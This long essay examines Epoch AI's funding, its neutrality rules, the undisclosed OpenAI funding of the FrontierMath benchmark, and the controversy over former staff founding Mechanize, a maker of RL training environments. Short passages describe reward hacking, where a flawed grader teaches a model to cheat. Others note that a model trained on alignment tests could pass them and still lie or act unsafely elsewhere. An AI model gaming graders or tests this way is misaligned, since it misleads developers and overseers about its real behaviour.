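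Epoch AI also gives some advice for free. In 2025 its staff briefed members of the US Congress at an Aspen Institute conference, spoke to congressional staff and to the UK's AI directorate, and took part in the first meeting of a British government council on AI and energy. Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, a research group, wrote in reply to the user survey that all camps in Washington trusted Epoch because they did not suspect it of "motivated reasoning". Epoch selected that reply for publication, but it is consistent with how people on opposite sides of the threshold debate use the data.

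Epoch discloses the size of its larger grants, such as the $22.7 million that Coefficient Giving gave in October 2026. It does not disclose what each client pays, including how much the EU AI Office pays for advice. Engagements worth less than $30,000 may not appear at all.

To protect its reputation for neutrality, Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies. Its *Funders* page gives the example of a compute threshold. Staff may estimate how many developers a threshold would affect and point out that keeping that number small would require raising the threshold, but they may not say that the government should raise it. The 2025 projection follows this rule. It concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold would have to handle many more models or change the threshold, and leaves the choice to policymakers.

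Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote a study for the Commission with Heim, who had helped to found Epoch, and two others. It contains the sentence "We recommend adjusting the threshold to 10^26 FLOP", although Epoch uses the threshold as its example of a question on which it won't make recommendations. The study states that authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor an endorsement by an author's organisation, so Epoch did not formally break its rule. Still, a European official who reads a recommendation by Epoch's director, supported by Epoch's data, can hardly be expected to separate the director's view from Epoch's. The four were part of a group of 15 outside experts who also advised on the Commission's guidelines for developers, and the AI Office later became Epoch's client.

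The distinction between pointing out consequences and recommending a policy is worth keeping, but it is less clear than the rule suggests. A forecast of 235 models makes a fixed threshold look unworkable. A forecast of how dangerous a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could be by 2030, after several more years of algorithmic progress, might make the same threshold look too high. Epoch's researchers mention that a fixed threshold will cover increasingly capable models, but they quantify only the regulator's workload.

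## January to April 2025: undisclosed OpenAI funding and the question of Epoch's purpose

Epoch depends on a reputation for having no stake in how fast AI develops. That reputation suffered in January 2025, when many people learned that OpenAI had paid for Epoch's best-known benchmark and could see most of it. Around the same time, a critic on the forum LessWrong complained more broadly about Epoch's trend data and its silence on risk, and Sevilla gave an unusually frank reply.

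FrontierMath is a test made up of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. A model may have been trained on published problems and their solutions, so a good score on those could reflect only memorization. More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for the test. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch's staff told them not to discuss the problems by email. Many assumed that no AI company would see their work.

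### How the funding came out

The main events took less than three months:

- 7 November 2024: Epoch announced FrontierMath. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose its involvement but had not received it, so the accompanying paper did not mention OpenAI.
- 20 December: OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%. About seven hours earlier, a new version of the FrontierMath paper had appeared with a sentence thanking OpenAI for its support. It did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.
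- By 19 January 2025: a contractor on the project complained on LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many contributors had known nothing about the connection.
- 21 January: the press criticism reached Fortune, with Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.
- By 24 January: Besiroglu had published a longer apology and OpenAI had given its own account, according to a running summary by bruce, in *bruce's shortform*.

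The words in Fortune's headline came from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). He was attacking OpenAI's presentation of o3, which he thought exaggerated how close the company was to AGI. He also wanted OpenAI to explain what advantage its access had given it. OpenAI had not yet told Meyer whether it had used that access in training.

One LessWrong commenter estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to produce. Open Philanthropy's grant to Epoch in April 2024 was $4.1 million, so OpenAI may have been an important source of Epoch's income that year.

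### What Epoch admitted

Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied under the contractor's post that Epoch had made a mistake. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3. He thought Epoch should have negotiated harder and made openness with its mathematicians a condition of the deal. Staff had told some of the mathematicians that an AI laboratory was paying, but not systematically, and they had not named the laboratory.

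The contract only partly explains why Epoch AI did not tell all contributors about OpenAI's funding. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that it had always been free to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor. Sevilla later wrote for Epoch AI that it had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked. A contributor who believed they were working on a nonprofit's private test had little reason to ask.

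The undisclosed funding matters even if OpenAI never misused the problems. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* points out that some of the mathematicians might have refused to take part if they had known about it, and that OpenAI could have been paying people to improve AI capabilities against their wishes. The contractor added that people often accept lower pay from a charity than for a project commissioned by OpenAI.

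Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly without waiting to be asked. It made further commitments in June. It did not end the arrangement with OpenAI, which had already commissioned a set of even harder problems.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for all but a "holdout" set of 50. It would receive those 50 problems without the solutions, so that Epoch could test OpenAI's models against solutions that no developer had.

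Besiroglu's first reply read as though the holdout set already existed. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that his team was still developing it and had not yet verified o3's score, though he personally believed the score was legitimate. The economist Paul Romer quoted Glazer's admission in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and called the episode the collapse of FrontierMath. That seems too strong, since Epoch could still finish the holdout set and test other companies' models. But the 25% score had not been independently verified when OpenAI announced it.

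A holdout set of 50 problems can reveal blatant cheating, but not a modest advantage. Suppose a model can solve 25% of such problems. Its score on a random set of 50 would fall between about 13% and 37% in 95% of cases, just by chance. A drop from 25% on the main set to 18% on the holdout would therefore be weak evidence of an advantage.

### Training on a test and steering by it

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Commenters urged Epoch to get this in writing. One contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, because outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept it.

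A ban on training would also not cover a use that several commenters considered more valuable. A laboratory's researchers can build many small versions of a model, run each on the test and keep the changes that raise the score. The problems then guide the research even if no model trains on them. If Epoch held the test and graded only finished models, the single score at the end would tell the public how good the model is but give researchers much less help in choosing between designs. Worked solutions might also help researchers check a model's reasoning as well as its final answers.

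Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". His denial covers using the data to steer development as well as training on it. It is plausible for o3 because the mathematicians apparently began writing problems only in about September 2024, which left OpenAI little time to use them before December. The contractor, who had originally passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, accepted that it might have been wrong. But McAleese's statement covered only those two models, and the contractor still expected OpenAI to use the dataset for later ones, asking what else would make such a test so valuable to a laboratory.

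Some people thought the criticism had gone too far. Rute (2025), writing in an online forum for users of the Lean proof checker, agreed that Epoch had made a "huge mistake" but noted that until recently most benchmarks had been public, so any company could train on them. This is a fair defence of FrontierMath as a test, but it does not answer the complaint about consent. A public benchmark also gives every laboratory the same access, whereas OpenAI was the only laboratory with access to FrontierMath.

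### Claybrough's charge

Jonathan Claybrough, a software engineer who had moved into AI safety and sat on the board of a French AI safety centre, criticised Epoch's work beyond FrontierMath. He wrote on LessWrong that Epoch seemed to be doing a lot of work that would accelerate AI. In his view, it was telling investors and policymakers that AI was "a huge economic deal", showing them which bottlenecks to work around, and building benchmarks for laboratories to optimise for. If nobody yet knew how to make AGI do what people intend, as many on LessWrong believed, then Epoch was making a catastrophe more likely.

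He also thought Epoch was doing nothing visible to reduce the danger. Its latest podcast episode discussed at length how AI might replace human workers within five to ten years but, he said, didn't even hint at risk. This puzzled him because two of Epoch's funders, Open Philanthropy and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, appeared to care about AI risk. Tallinn gave Epoch $600,000 that January, according to Epoch AI.

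The exchange probably took place in the second half of January 2025. Claybrough tagged Sevilla, Besiroglu and Ege Erdil as people who had appeared on the podcast, and those three were the speakers in its first episode, Epoch After Hours' *AI in 2030, Scaling Bottlenecks, and Explosive Growth* (2025). Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours* dates that episode to 17 January and the next to 28 March. *You Better Mechanize*, from the newsletter thezvi, also reproduces a spring remark by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, dating a quotation from Sevilla to about three months earlier.

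### Sevilla's reply

Sevilla had answered a milder version of the question in his October 2024 interview with AXRP. He accepted that understanding AI better helps people build it, at least to some extent, but thought that companies already knew much of what Epoch published. He was unsure how fast AI should develop. On some days he thought society would be better off with more time, and on others that it should take the risk and go faster.

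By the time he answered Claybrough, he leaned towards slightly faster AI development, though he wrote that he was speaking personally and that other managers at Epoch might disagree. He took AI risk seriously and was still motivated in large part by getting evidence about it. But he had grown more sceptical of the risk over the previous two years because of society's reaction to AI, his own part in several risk evaluations, and progress that had been more gradual than he had expected ten years earlier. He now worried less about a violent AI takeover than about the concentration of AI development and how ordinary humans would keep their wealth over the very long term.

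He also said he "selfishly" wanted AI to arrive soon enough to benefit his parents, his friends and himself, and that he would accept some added risk for that, but not an unlimited amount. He felt very nervous about this position because he considered his beliefs brittle.

On Epoch's silence, Sevilla confirmed that Claybrough had noticed something real. Management was choosing not to talk about AI risk, or work on measuring it, in public. He explained the choice in three ways:

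- The managers disagreed about risk, so they had no shared view to present.
- They believed that discussing it would alienate stakeholders who were sceptical of AI risk.
- The evidence fell below the standard at which they were comfortable writing about it.

Staff opinion on the risk was also mixed, with some very worried and others sceptical. The more outspoken tended to be sceptics, but Sevilla said that nobody at Epoch dismissed the risk altogether.

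Claybrough had suggested that Epoch might be building up its influence before speaking out. Some stakeholders had told Sevilla they wanted that, but he was not comfortable with it and told readers to expect about the same level of communication even as Epoch's influence grew. Better evidence or better tools for discussing risk might change this. He thought the podcast was a good example of what to expect. Towards the end, the speakers had discussed how biological humans might come to own a shrinking share of the economy, through either an AI takeover or a peaceful transition. Epoch preferred abstractions its staff had studied to stories in which they had little confidence.

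Sevilla thought Open Philanthropy mainly wanted evidence for its own forecasts. Two of its senior staff had particularly praised Epoch's paper on algorithmic progress for that reason. He had turned down some of their suggested topics, and said Epoch had complete editorial control.

Finally, he accepted part of the main charge. He said that, to help people make better-informed decisions, Epoch would publish work that "plausibly" sped up AI. His examples were FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training, probably Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's study of data movement. He did not mention the 2022 policy of withholding work whose harms outweighed its benefits.

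### Does it matter if Epoch says nothing about risk?

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended Epoch. He understood that most of its staff were concerned about AI risk, though many expected AI to develop more slowly than others in the community did. He said they were not exactly hiding these views. He doubted a few words on the podcast would change any minds, because its small audience mostly knew the arguments already. Requiring everyone who worries about AI to say so in everything they produce would, he said, be "annoying and preachy". He thought Epoch could do good simply by telling people where AI was heading.

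Another commenter replied that not every episode had to mention risk, but that never mentioning it would be strange. The commenter argued that listeners would reasonably conclude that these well-informed people were not very worried, and that listeners need not worry either. A third participant thought the many experts who do speak about risk would correct that impression, and that visible disagreement encourages people to look into the question themselves.

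Nanda is probably right about the podcast. His argument is weaker for Epoch's reports, which reach officials and investors who may never have read LessWrong. Sevilla's second reason strengthens this objection, because the stakeholders Epoch feared alienating are the least likely to hear about the risk from anyone else they trust.

The third reason, weak evidence, is sound when applied to a story about how an AI might seize power, because nobody can measure that the way they can measure chip sales. But Epoch had published very uncertain work on other subjects, such as its August 2024 estimate of how much consumption a society might give up for earlier automation. Epoch was therefore willing to speculate publicly about AI's benefits but applied a stricter standard to its dangers. An organisation that is neutral about whether AI progress is good should apply the same standard to both.

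### A benchmark and a trend line

Claybrough grouped benchmarks with trend data, but the two could speed up AI in different ways. Researchers at a laboratory can use a benchmark every day to decide which version of a model to develop. A chart of training compute does not help with that decision, and any effect it has on spending or planning is much harder to trace.

The remedies differ too. Epoch could have kept FrontierMath to itself, tested every company's finished models and published the scores. The public would have learned about as much, while OpenAI would have lost most of its advantage. Critics could therefore object to the terms of the deal without objecting to the research. No similar compromise exists for trend data, because everyone gets the same public figures. Anyone who thinks trend data does more harm than good has to argue that Epoch should not publish it, or should not collect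 it at all.

A benchmark can help a laboratory, but it is harder to show that this one made much difference. OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself, and Rute mentions that another mathematics project, funded by the trading firm XTX, had paid mathematicians to produce similar tests. Epoch's trend data is also partly replaceable. However, when the AXRP host suggested that Epoch might forecast AI trends better than the companies do, Sevilla agreed to some extent, saying that the companies concentrated on details while Epoch looked at the overall picture. If that is true, the companies learn something new from Epoch's data, and his earlier assurance that they already knew much of it is less comforting.

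Some of Epoch's work falls between these two cases. A study of how to spread training across many chips, or of which shortages will limit the next generation of models, contains engineering analysis that a developer could act on. Claybrough's remark about bottlenecks applies much more to this work than to a database of past models. A government could use the same analysis to judge how soon larger models could arrive and where it could intervene.

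One commenter in the FrontierMath thread thought the benefits of informing the world outweighed the harm from faster progress. This person thought how abruptly powerful AI arrived mattered more than when it arrived, and that FrontierMath had no clear effect on the abruptness. Another commenter agreed that abruptness mattered more but still thought the harm outweighed the benefits, especially because Epoch avoided discussing risk. On this view, a rising test score does little to make people safer unless someone also explains why they should be concerned about it.

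## April 2025: former Epoch staff found Mechanize

Sevilla had told Claybrough that Epoch would publish work that might speed up AI as a side effect of informing people. A few months later, three of his colleagues founded Mechanize, a company intended to speed up AI. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, published on 17 April 2025, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that they would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They defined the potential market as everything that employers pay workers, about $18 trillion a year in the United States and about $60 trillion worldwide.

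Mechanize's first investors were Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and his investing partner Daniel Gross; Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel; Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic; and Marcus Abramovitch.

According to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025), Barnett had left Epoch before the announcement, while Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, and Erdil planned to stay for about another month. Epoch counts four departures, but most accounts name only these three. The news drew immediate criticism of both Epoch and the new company.

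### What Mechanize sells

Mechanize makes reinforcement learning (RL) environments, in which AI models practise work. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch's newsletter, explain that an environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as running code or clicking a button, and the files and software those actions affect. Each task adds a prompt that states the goal and a grader that scores the result.

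Suppose the software of an online shop charges customers twice if they reload the payment page. An engineer could turn this bug into a task as follows:

1. The engineer copies the shop's code as it was just before someone fixed the bug, and adds the tools needed to edit and run it. Later versions have to go, because a model could find the fix there and copy it.
2. The engineer writes tests and tries them on the code before and after the human's fix. At least one test should fail before the fix, and all of them should pass after it.
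3. The prompt asks the model to stop the double charge. The model reads the files, changes the code, runs it and submits its work.
4. The grader runs the tests. A second language model then checks the work against a list of criteria, such as whether new error messages use the shop's translation system.
5. The model attempts the task many times, and the training software uses the scores to adjust its parameters.

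In the last step, common training methods compare each attempt's score with the average. If 16 of 64 attempts succeed and score 1, and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each success is then 0.75 above the average and each failure 0.25 below it. The software makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted a model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task when the success rate reached about 70%.

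Grading is the hardest part of making a task. Mechanize says that an engineer needs about a week to make one, and that checking and correcting the grader usually takes most of that time. In one faulty task, the model had instructions to submit its work to the "main branch". It submitted the work to the main branch of its own copy of the project, so the grader found nothing and gave it zero. The opposite error, a high score for work that doesn't solve the problem, is more dangerous because training then teaches the model to cheat. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to such "reward hacking" as the most important sign of quality.

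### Who buys environments

The main customers are companies that train leading models. For pre-training they could use text people had already written, but they have to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. If they run out of good tasks, they waste much of the extra compute they use for this training.

Kourabi and Patel (2026) reported in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that Anthropic was working with more than a dozen suppliers by January 2026. They thought Anthropic wanted many competing suppliers so that prices would fall. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins. Google already owned products such as Docs and Sheets, so it had less need to buy imitations of office software.

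Mechanize faces a risk because it depends on a few large customers that want lower prices and can make environments themselves. Its market is also far smaller than the world's $60 trillion in wages. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, about one sixty-thousandth of that total.

### The argument for automating ordinary work

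The founders were betting that most of the value of AI would come from ordinary work rather than from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase that echoes Amodei's prediction of AI systems making rapid scientific discoveries. Researchers earn only a small part of the world's wages, which gives this view some support. But wages are a poor measure of what research is worth, because a new drug can be worth far more than the salaries of the people who discovered it.

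The founders thought the models of 2025 could not do most ordinary work because they were unreliable, handled long tasks badly and could not carry out long-term plans. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) blamed a lack of suitable training data. It compared this to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980, which would have been far too little even with enough compute. The founders planned to train models first on records of professionals at work and then in RL environments. The first stage matters because a model that always fails gets no useful signal from the second.

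They also expected models trained in many varied environments to develop skills that carry over to new jobs. The whole plan depends on this, because if models mostly learn the particular tasks they practise, someone will have to build new environments for every occupation and update them as the work changes. The founders acknowledged that reinforcement learning had so far produced narrow skills, but thought more and better environments would solve the problem.

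Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimated how much practice this might take. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained its R1 model on about 600,000 mathematics problems. A person spending five minutes on each would need about six years of continuous work to solve them. R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and using 1,000 times as much compute in the same way would require about 6,000 years' worth of tasks. The founders thought 10,000 years was the right order of magnitude, similar to the human effort behind Windows Server 2008.

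They suggested producing so many tasks by asking models to recreate existing programs from detailed specifications. Grading would be simpler because the new program should behave exactly like the original. They doubted that this would be enough for full automation, since a model could become very good at copying software and still be bad at management or open-ended planning.

The founders were similarly cautious about software engineering, their first target. Erdil and colleagues expected AI to write most code soon, but software engineers also decide what to build, plan features and coordinate with other teams. Replacing them completely would require AI that could do nearly everything a person does at a computer. The founders therefore thought software engineering might be one of the first office jobs AI began to automate, but one of the last it automated fully.

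### How much to pay for a task

In August 2025 the founders argued that AI companies should pay much more for each task. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, compared the price of a task with the cost of the compute that a model uses on it:

- They expected an attempt to take about 500,000 tokens within a year. They started from 100,000 tokens and used Epoch's finding that attempts were getting five times longer each year.
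- At Grok 4's price of $15 per million tokens, one attempt would cost $7.50, and 64 attempts would cost $480.
- If a company used the task five times, the total would be $2,400.

A company that spends $2,400 on compute for a task has good reason to pay more for a good task. The founders predicted that within about a year companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task. They used one of Epoch's public figures to argue for higher prices for their own product. This is a clear commercial use of the data, but it is not evidence that any customer paid more because of it.

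The calculation probably overstates the cost because the price customers pay for tokens includes a profit margin. The founders used that price because a company could sell the same computing capacity to customers, but that holds only if there are enough customers to buy it all. If compute cost a third of the selling price, the total would be $800. The argument also gives no exact ratio between spending on tasks and spending on compute.

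Barber and Denain later found that most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and that complex software tasks could cost $20,000 but rarely did. That range is mostly below what the founders predicted, though Barber and Denain were writing before the year was over. Developers also still used cheap tasks. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub. An engineer working at Mechanize's rate of one task a week would need almost 500 years to make that many by hand.

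### GATE and the company's thesis

In March 2025, shortly before the announcement, Epoch published *GATE*, the economic model of automation that the founders had helped to write. It simulates a loop:

1. Society invests in chips and in research on better hardware and software, which increases effective compute.
2. Using more of this compute for training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Using more of it to run AI provides more "digital workers" for each of those tasks.
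3. The economy produces more.
4. Society invests part of the extra output in AI, and the loop starts again.

The main result is that economic growth can accelerate, because automation helps pay for further automation. How fast this happens depends on the settings the user chooses, including how easily one kind of work can replace another.

To see why that setting matters, suppose every product takes one hour of task A and one hour of task B, and AI takes over A completely. If the people who did A can all move to B, output doubles, but it can't grow further until AI can do B as well. If they leave the workforce instead, output doesn't increase. *GATE* includes both possibilities for displaced workers, though it also lets users assume that tasks depend on each other less rigidly than in this example.

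The model is based on the same central idea as Mechanize, that automating one task after another could make the whole economy grow much faster. But it provides no evidence for the company's two more specific bets. One is that a lack of training data is holding automation back. *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of data, so in the simulation more effective compute leads to more automation without anyone having to build training environments.

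The other bet is that ordinary work will be worth more than research by AI "geniuses". The model can't be used to compare the two because it leaves out the effect of research outside AI on productivity, including the medical or scientific discoveries that such systems might make.

The simulation also assumes that a planner chooses investments to benefit a single representative consumer. This makes it more useful for studying how much a society should invest in AI than for predicting what companies will do, and it can't show who would gain or lose from automation.

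### What would happen to wages

Besiroglu first responded to the worry about jobs by saying that wages would rise, because people would become more valuable in work that AI could not do. This is plausible while such work exists. In the two-task example, people who can do B are in great demand once AI does A. But Mechanize wants to automate all work, and if it succeeded, no such work would remain.

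His second answer, which Dyos also quotes, was that people receive income from rents, dividends and government welfare as well as wages. This answer fits full automation better, but many people own little property and few shares. Their incomes would depend on what governments decided to give them once employers no longer needed their work. Sevilla had raised the same worry in his reply to Claybrough.

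Kourabi and Patel questioned whether AI would soon replace skilled workers. They pointed to OpenAI's finding, in one study, that its models helped experts finish tasks faster and more cheaply, and to radiology, where people had wrongly predicted automation years before. They thought call-centre work was at much greater risk. Mechanize's founders also expected AI to assist workers before replacing them, so this evidence counts more against the speed of their plan than against its final outcome.

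### Whether automation is inevitable

The founders made their most ambitious defence in October 2025, in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argued that people can choose only whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. Inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, for example, filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The founders thought societies could restrict a technology like nuclear power, which has good substitutes, but could not forgo one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. They treated human cloning as an exception, because any competitive benefit would take decades to appear.

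In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replied that societies do choose which technologies to develop. The founders had listed the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations all made, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and did not use them for transport. Governments also subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. Drago argued that people could likewise put money and talent into AI that makes workers more productive, so that it could compete with AI that replaces them. He also objected that no evidence could refute the founders' claim if they treated every technology people had held back as lacking a decisive advantage.

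Drago is right that these examples undermine the idea that inventions come in a fixed order. They are weaker evidence that societies can permanently give up something as profitable as automated labour, since the wheel and renewable energy both spread eventually. But timing is what matters for judging Mechanize, and its founders accepted that automation could be delayed. If someone else would automate the economy anyway, the company can only make it happen sooner, so the founders need to show that sooner is better.

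The founders' main reasons were material abundance and medical advances that could greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people now alive. These are large benefits, and people who died before they arrived would miss them. *Water Above the Ocean*, an essay that largely accepts that technology shapes society, criticizes the founders for offering a paragraph and a half of possibilities and no evidence that the result would be good. The founders also did not weigh these benefits against the chance that developers would lose control of advanced AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought founding Mechanize made sense if AGI was relatively far off and speeding up AI would not make its problems harder to solve, as the founders believed, but he thought those beliefs were wrong.

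### Mechanize by late 2026

Mechanize has remained a supplier. It says that it sells environments to "the leading AI labs", does not train models itself, and is currently focused on automating software engineering. It has around 35 staff. In August 2026 it was advertising software engineering jobs in San Francisco with salaries of $300,000 to $400,000, plus shares and a bonus.

Neither Mechanize nor the investors have confirmed a reported valuation of $500 million. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, a page that tracks company news, lists a $9.1 million investment at that valuation on 24 April 2026, which would have bought less than 2% of the company. Signalbase, another tracker, gives the same amount but no valuation. Distill Intelligence lists the investors as Marco Mascorro, Adam D'Angelo and Devendra Chaplot, while Signalbase lists Friedman and Collison, who had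 backed Mechanize from the start.

Such a valuation would not be unusual in this market. Palazzolo reported in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a competitor, was in talks to raise money at a valuation of about $750 million. In July 2026 Mercor, a much larger company that recruits experts to write and grade tasks, bought the environment maker Deeptune. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Mercor had been valued at $10 billion the previous October.

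Mechanize has also begun recruiting for AI safety work. Its job listing *Research Engineer, Alignment* offers $500,000 a year, more than the company offers its other engineers, to build tests of whether models flatter users, lie or take unsafe actions. Such tests could help developers find dangerous behaviour before releasing a model. Their value will depend partly on how customers use them, because a model trained on the tests could learn to pass them and still behave badly elsewhere.

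## April 2025 to 2026: the criticism of Epoch and its response

Some of the criticism that followed the launch of Mechanize had little to do with Epoch. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who said he had "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but thought that automating most human labour would be "a huge loss for most humans".

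Other critics blamed Epoch itself, or thought the founders had wronged the people who funded its research. Several of these complaints depend on what kind of organisation Epoch had claimed to be.

### Was Epoch a safety organisation?

Outsiders often described Epoch as an AI safety organisation or something close to it. Zvi Mowshowitz called it an AI safety organisation in thezvi, and Dyos called it an AI governance institution. On a forum popular with effective altruists, the person who posted the news thought it was bad that people had left a "safety-focused" organisation to speed up AI. Another user asked whether Epoch had ever been safety-focused, since it seemed to be trying only to understand what was happening in AI.

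Epoch's 2022 mission statement supports the second user's view, because the founders promised to clarify how transformative AI would develop but did not promise to make it safer or delay it.

However, Open Philanthropy funded Epoch under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It recommended $1.96 million in June 2022, according to *Epoch — General Support (2022)*, and made a $6.9 million grant in 2023. A grant to expand Sevilla's research group, paid through an organisation called AI Safety Support, came under the same programme, according to the grant text in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Research on Trends in Machine Learning*. Epoch also appealed to effective altruists for donations in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs to them in December 2024. One forum user thought readers of those appeals could reasonably have assumed that Epoch shared their concerns, because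 it had not told them otherwise.

In April 2025 Sevilla wrote that he had helped to start Epoch to get more evidence on AI and AI risk, and had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned more. His account is the best evidence against the claim that Epoch was never about safety. Epoch was researching a question that mattered greatly to safety donors, but it had not promised them a particular answer or told them what its staff would do with what they learned.

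Tao Lin, who had talked to all three founders over several years, wrote that they discussed safety in good faith but never seemed opposed to speeding up AI. "I don't feel betrayed," he added. Oliver Habryka disagreed. He thought they had clearly communicated safety priorities online, and quoted a January 2025 statement that AI risks were worth taking seriously. But the statement was by Sevilla, who was not one of the three, and who had said in the same discussion that he leaned towards slightly faster AI development.

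### Safety money and the people it trained

According to Epoch's list of donors, Open Philanthropy had given it about $13.3 million by the end of March 2025. Some of that money paid the founders while they built their knowledge and reputations. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, found it "particularly jarring" to see people use their work on public goods to speed up AI.

Besiroglu told Ngo that the founders had not been part of the AI safety community. According to thezvi, Ngo passed this on to his readers and agreed that the founders were a less central example than he had thought. He stood by the criticism because he believed they had benefited enough from dealing with that community.

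Ngo also argued more generally that people in AI safety are good at finding out what gives someone power over AI, and that somebody then uses that power as soon as possible. In December 2024 he had warned that the steps people were taking against automated AI research, such as publishing tests for it, looked very much like steps to bring it about. If he is right, hiring people with better intentions would only partly solve the problem, because others could still use the tests.

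Donors worried about AI risk did help to train people who now try to speed up AI. It is less clear whether those donors spent their money badly. They received the databases and papers they had paid for, and the founders could have learned much of the same material at an AI company, where they would probably have published less of it.

Chris Leong, another forum user, called Mechanize a "burning of the commons" because he thought it would harm people who had nothing to do with it. He argued that a forecasting organisation needs staff with different views, since a group that agrees about AI risk is more likely to share the same mistakes. It also needs outsiders to be able to talk freely to its staff. Both become harder, in his view, if donors and colleagues fear that anyone less worried about AI risk will use what they learn to start an AI company.

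Someone replied that screening people for their beliefs would create an intellectual bubble, and that the AI safety community should not rely only on forecasts from committed safety advocates. Leong agreed that screening could have bad side effects, but he thought the founders' decision had left funders with no good option.

This seems to me the most serious complaint about the departures, because it could be valid even if no one lied or broke an agreement.

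A waiting period before staff could join or found a company in the same field would be a milder remedy than screening. Governments often impose one on departing officials, but a loose community of donors and researchers cannot enforce one.

### Was anyone a traitor?

Barnett complained that a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" just for co-founding an AI startup. A forum user replied that the charge was instead that he had taken money from people who wanted to make AI safer and was now allegedly using the results to do the opposite.

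Barnett denied this. He wrote that he had never taken money earmarked for slowing down AI, and that Mechanize was a new company with separate funding. As far as he knew, the grant that had supported him at Epoch included nothing about slowing AI down. He also thought it absurd that an employee should have to follow the views of a former employer's donors indefinitely.

The published grant descriptions are consistent with his account. They describe research on trends in machine learning and forecasts of advanced AI, and include no condition about what staff may do later. But they are only a paragraph long, and a full agreement could contain more.

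One commenter thought Barnett had answered too extreme a version of the charge, since an obligation could be temporary. If an environmental group spent several years training a young lawyer who then took a much better paid job at a timber company, many people would think less of the lawyer even if no contract forbade the move. The commenter would probably have cleared Barnett of breaking any such norm and thought "traitor" was the wrong word, but did not accept that only an explicit grant condition could create an obligation.

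The lawyer comparison only partly fits Mechanize, because the lawyer joined a group that openly opposed logging, whereas Epoch had never opposed faster AI. It also doesn't fit Mechanize's founders equally well. Barnett was an employee of Epoch, but Besiroglu had helped found and run it, so he was more responsible for what its donors believed. No one has shown that either of them broke a promise.

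The exchange became bitter. Barnett compared the readiness to believe an accusation without evidence to the behaviour of a cult, and later conceded that the phrase had probably "generated more heat than light". In November 2025 the founders replied to their critics more generally in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), where they complained that the AI safety community had no standard argument or single text for them to answer. The essay is about whether AI is dangerous, so it does not settle what people who leave a donor-funded organisation owe to its donors.

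### Would Mechanize use Epoch's work?

Habryka wondered whether Mechanize would have to pay Epoch for its benchmarks. The question was reasonable because the two organisations' work overlapped. Epoch said it had run pilot projects on benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, and Mechanize planned to build tests and training tasks for office jobs. Mechanize's founders had also argued in Epoch's newsletter that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, an idea that became the basis of their company.

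Barnett wrote that they did not plan to "meaningfully" use benchmarks, datasets or tools from his previous jobs "in any substantial capacity". Leong welcomed this but pointed out that "meaningfully" left a lot of room for interpretation. Barnett thought it unfair to keep treating the accusation as credible after he had denied it and nobody had produced evidence.

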